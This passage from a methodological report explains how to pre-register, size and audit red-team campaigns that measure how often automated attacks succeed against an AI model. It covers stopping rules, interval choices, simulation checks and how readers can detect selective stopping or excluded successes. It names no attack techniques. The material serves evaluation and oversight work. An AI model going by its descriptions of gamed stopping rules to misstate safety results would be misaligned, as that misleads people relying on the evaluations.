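Nearly every method described so far depends on decisions the evaluator makes before seeing any results, such as the recalculation rule, the number of successes to wait for and the version of the judge. The protocol records these decisions and lets outsiders check afterwards whether the evaluator kept to them.

### What existing guidance asks for

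The closest AI guidance is NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. No final version appears to have followed by early December. NIST's list of recent updates includes a newer draft, on how much AI help improves people's ability to carry out tasks, but no final AI 800-2. The list also omits the AI 800-2 draft, so it is weak evidence of whether a final version exists.

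The NIST AI 800-2 draft has three parts, on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary and does not focus on adversarial testing. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the draft's advice to consider publishing results for individual test items as well as totals, and to release transcripts. The Princeton researchers also want evaluators to run every task several times and report how much its results vary. This approach suits a team that wants to know whether an agent fails predictably, but not one that needs an upper bound on rare successes.

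The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, builds on the NIST draft in its guidance. It asks evaluators to define their objectives before developing or running an evaluation. If they refine the protocol along the way, it asks them to record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. The guidance does not cover red teaming, and it leaves open whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

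The E20 draft published by FDA is more useful for a study whose size can change. Before the trial, it asks sponsors to document

- why they want an adaptive design, compared with simpler alternatives,
- what may change, when, and by what rule,
- how they will analyse the results,
- who will carry out the interim analysis and who will act on it,
- how they will keep interim results confidential, and
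- how the design performs, with a simulation report if the case for the design depends on simulations.

Drug companies submit this documentation to regulators before the trial starts. A red team usually has no regulator to send it to, but it can give a dated copy to an outside organisation.

### A protocol for one campaign

The following example is for a team that wants to know how often a set of automated attacks succeeds against a new model. The attacks are already frozen, so the campaign only measures them.

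| Entry | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Claim and estimand | The average success rate of a single run, over all prompts the frozen attack generator can produce, against one fixed version of the model and its filters |
| Prompt population | New prompts drawn at random from the generator, none of them used during the search for attacks |
| Scoring rule | A named judge model flags responses, and two people confirm each apparent success against a written definition |
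| First stage | 300 prompts, run once each, with the interim look after the team has scored all of them |
| Adaptation rule | 0 successes: stop and report an upper bound. 1 to 15: continue to the 16th success. 16 or more: recalculate for a margin of ±3 points |
| Minimum and maximum | 300 and 8,000 prompts |
| Analysis | An exact upper bound, an inverse binomial interval or a Wilson interval, depending on which part of the rule applied |
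| Access to interim results | A script applies the rule, and the reviewers who confirm successes have no say in when to stop |
| If the budget runs out | An exact interval for all the prompts completed so far |

The protocol's first entry is easy to leave vague. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. The entry should therefore name the evaluation and the score, and state whether the claim extends beyond the prompts tested.

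The scoring rule also has to cover runs that crash or time out. For example, the team could repeat each one once and count it as missing if it crashes or times out again. If the team decides which runs to exclude case by case after reading the transcripts, it can accidentally remove successes.

Running out of money does little harm if the prompts are in random order and the results did not influence the spending. For example, if the campaign reaches its maximum of 8,000 prompts with only seven successes, the team reports a rate of 0.09%, with a 95% interval from about 0.04% to 0.18%. If a manager cancels the campaign because the results look bad, however, the stopping point depends on the results, so the protocol should list the permitted reasons for stopping early.

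A team can write much of the protocol as code. UK AISI's *Early Stopping*, a page of documentation for Inspect, describes an interface that lets evaluators supply their own rule for skipping test cases or repeated runs, based on the results so far. Saving the script with the protocol removes most doubts about what the rule meant.

### Three possible interim results

**No successes.** If none of 300 independent prompts succeeds, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. Under the protocol above, the team stops there and reports the bound. If 1% is too high to support the decision, the team can write a zero-failure plan into the protocol instead. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 clean runs in total, which is 2,695 beyond the first 300. Even safe systems often fail such plans, so the protocol must specify what the team does after a success. Continuing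 to the 16th success is a reasonable choice.

**With three successes**, the estimated rate is 1%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 2.9%. Reaching 16 successes, including these three, takes on average 16 divided by the true rate, so the interval implies an expected total of roughly 550 to 7,700 runs. The team cannot narrow this range at the interim look and should have money for the upper end before it starts. If the 16th success comes on run 1,900, the estimate is 0.79%, with an interval from 0.48% to 1.30%.

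**Sixty successes.** The estimated rate is 20%, which is common enough for ordinary re-estimation. The formula for a margin of ±3 points gives

n = 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.03² = 683 prompts,

so the team runs 383 more. A fixed design for the worst case would have taken 1,068.

A team that chose among these plans after the interim look could pick whichever one suited it. With three successes, the formula for ±3 points gives a total of only 43 prompts, so the team could announce that it had already reached its target precision and stop at a rate of 1%. With five or six successes, the same team might have preferred to continue in the hope that the rate would fall. Each plan looks reasonable by itself, so a reader of the final report couldn't tell that the team had chosen it after seeing the interim results.

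### Checking the rule by simulation

Fixing the rule in advance prevents this kind of choice, but the rule can still have worse error rates than the methods it combines. Each of the three intervals has a 5% chance of missing the true rate when a team uses it alone. When the first 300 results determine which interval the team reports, the evaluator can estimate the chance of a miss by simulating the whole campaign many times at known success rates.

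```
for rate in 0.1%, 0.99%, 1%, 5%, 20%:
    repeat 100,000 times:
        k = number of successes in 300 runs at this rate
        if k = 0:
            n = 300
            interval = 0 to 0.9936%
        else if k < 16:
            add runs until 16 successes or n = 8,000
            if 16 successes: interval = 9.1/n to 24.7/n
            else: interval = exact binomial interval
        else:
            p = k / 300
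            n = larger of 300 and 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / 0.03²
            add runs up to n
            interval = Wilson interval
        record n, the estimate, and whether the interval misses the rate
    print share of misses, average error, and average and range of n
```

For a rule this simple, the binomial distribution gives approximate answers without a simulation. The next table shows them.

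| True rate | No successes in the first 300 | 1 to 15 | 16 or more | Average total runs | Intervals that miss the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 26% | Almost 0 | 2,300 | 1% |
| 1% | 5% | 95% | Almost 0 | 1,520 | 9% |
| 5% | Almost 0 | 57% | 43% | 340 | 5% |
| 20% | 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 100% | 680 | 5% |

When the true rate is 1%, the intervals miss it almost twice as often as they should. About 5% of campaigns have no successes and give an upper bound just below 1%. Another 4.5% or so continue to the 16th success and give an interval that misses because of ordinary sampling error. These are separate campaigns, so the two error rates add.

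The team can fix this by dividing the permitted 5% error between the two outcomes. If it allows a 1% chance of error for the upper bound and 4% for the inverse binomial interval, the share of misses falls below 4% at a true rate of 1% and stays near or below 5% at the other rates. The upper bound after 300 clean runs then rises from 1% to 1.5%, and the inverse binomial interval widens slightly.

The choice of simulated rates can hide a flaw in the rule. At 0.99%, just under the upper bound, the original rule misses only about 4.5% of the time, so a simulation that included 0.9% but skipped 1% would not have revealed the problem. ICH asks sponsors to justify that their grid of assumptions is fine enough, and suggests 100,000 or more repetitions for estimating Type I error. With 100,000 repetitions, chance moves an estimated error rate of 5% by about 0.07 percentage points, compared with 0.7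 points for 1,000 repetitions.

ICH also wants the simulation to include a simpler design for comparison. The natural choice here is the fixed campaign of 1,068 prompts. When the true rate is 5% or 20%, the adaptive plan estimates it to within the same ±3 points with far fewer prompts. At 1%, the adaptive plan uses about 450 more prompts than the fixed campaign and obtains 16 successes instead of about 11. A team that expects rare successes and can tolerate a rough estimate may reasonably prefer the fixed campaign.

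The simulation should then deliberately violate the rule's assumptions. Suppose the attack generator produces prompts in families of ten, so the 300 prompts come from only 30 families, with an intraclass correlation of 0.3. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of no success in the first stage rises from 5% to about 27%. The team would then wrongly report a rate below 1% in more than a quarter of such campaigns. The team can still change the first stage at this point, for example by taking one prompt from each of 300 families.

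ICH asks for the simulation report to include the code, the random seed and a few examples of single simulated trials. The examples show the people who have to approve the budget how far one campaign can exceed the average. For instance, the average total may be 1,520 runs, but one simulated campaign took 2,500.

### How to judge a published campaign

Readers can start checking a finished campaign by comparing the protocol with what the team did. Under the E20 draft, sponsors should report the actual number and timing of interim analyses, the results that led to each change, whether each change followed the planned rule, and the reasons for any departure. They should also provide the committee's records. If a red team publishes the same information, readers can do much of the checking with arithmetic. For example, if 60 of the first 300 prompts succeeded, they can apply the formula and confirm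 that the total should be 683.

Many published evaluations disclose much less. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their evaluations. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older, static benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models. Ghaderi scored the papers alone and in a single pass, so the exact figures are uncertain. The papers introduced benchmarks and were not red-team reports, but red-team reports may have similar gaps.

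#### A total with no stated rule

Suppose a team reports that attacks succeeded on 84 of 540 prompts, or 15.6%, but doesn't explain why it stopped at 540. The team may have planned that number, run out of money, or stopped when the rate looked good. An ordinary interval of ±3.1 points is justified in the first case and usually in the second, but not in the third.

A cautious reader can replace the reported interval with a confidence sequence, which allows for any stopping rule. The variance-based formula, with its constant set for a campaign of about 1,000 runs, widens the interval to ±4.8 points. If the conclusion still holds with the wider interval, the missing stopping rule matters little. This check does not help with very rare successes, because the formula is too approximate for them.

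With the results in their original order, a reader could check more closely by plotting the running success rate and seeing whether the campaign ended just after the rate crossed a threshold. One such ending is weak evidence, since running rates often finish near a high or low point by chance. The same pattern in several campaigns by one team would be stronger evidence.

#### Runs counted as independent prompts

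A report of "300 attempts without a success" may describe 30 prompts run ten times each. If success rates follow a beta distribution with an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the 95% upper bound on the success rate for new prompts is about 2.3%, compared with 1% for 300 independent attempts. If each prompt either always succeeds or always fails, the bound is 9.5%, the same as for 30 prompts run once each. A reader who knows nothing about the correlation should use 9.5%.

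To calculate a correct interval, the reader needs the number of distinct prompts and the result of every run, labelled by prompt and by the underlying trick or template.

#### A zero reported without a bound

A success rate of "0%" can come from a very small test. With no successes in 50 independent prompts, the upper bound on the true success rate is still 5.8%. Readers can calculate this bound from the number of distinct prompts if the team planned that number in advance and removed no successes during scoring. To check the scoring, they need to know how many responses the judge flagged, how many of the flagged responses human reviewers rejected, and how often the judge recognised known successes.

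A zero is especially misleading in a comparison. If a new safeguard allowed no successes in 50 prompts and the old one allowed two, an exact test of the difference gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.5. The results are compatible with the two safeguards being equally good, even though the new one may look perfect.

#### An extension after a near miss

To claim a success rate below 1%, a team can plan about 300 prompts and allow no successes, 473 and allow at most one, 628 and allow at most two, or 773 and allow at most three.

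If the team starts with 300 prompts and moves on to the next plan whenever the system fails the current one, up to three times, it will pass a system with a true rate of 1% in about 11% of campaigns instead of 5%. The final report might describe three successes in 773 prompts and cite a standard formula, and a reader couldn't tell from those numbers that the team had extended the campaign. A dated protocol would show whether the team planned 773 prompts from the start. Without one, the dates of the runs may show a pause after 300, 473 or 628 prompts.

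If the team discloses an extension and fixed its length beforehand, readers can still use the results of the additional prompts by themselves.

#### Missing runs

The results sometimes cover fewer prompts than the methods describe. Suppose a team ran 300 agent scenarios, 24 timed out, and attacks succeeded in three of the remaining 276. The reported rate is 1.1%. If attacks had succeeded in all 24 missing runs, the rate would have been 9%. That extreme is unlikely, but completing a harmful task takes longer than refusing it, so the missing runs may well include a higher share of successes than the completed ones. A reader needs the number of missing runs for each system, the reasons they are missing, and any partial transcripts.

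#### Stages that disagree

Readers need the results for each stage, with the versions of the model, filters and judge, to look for the cause of any difference between stages. Suppose 60 of the first 300 prompts succeeded and 50 of the next 383. The pooled rate of 16.1% (110 of 683) would not show that the rate fell from 20% to 13%, a difference that would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

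#### What a team should publish

All of these checks can use the same file, with one row for each run, and crashed runs should have rows too. Each row should contain the time, the stage, codes for the prompt and its family, the versions of the model and the judge, the judge's score and the human reviewer's decision. For campaigns that stop early to save money, the software can add its own record. UK AISI says the record kept by optstop lets others check a reported saving.

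Transcripts contain information that scores do not. In Princeton's tests of customer service agents, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations, a pattern visible in the transcripts but not in the accuracy figures. Red teams often have good reasons to withhold successful attacks, but those reasons rarely apply to a file of prompt codes and scores. An outside evaluator with access to the transcripts can then confirm that the codes stand for different prompts and that the successes are real.
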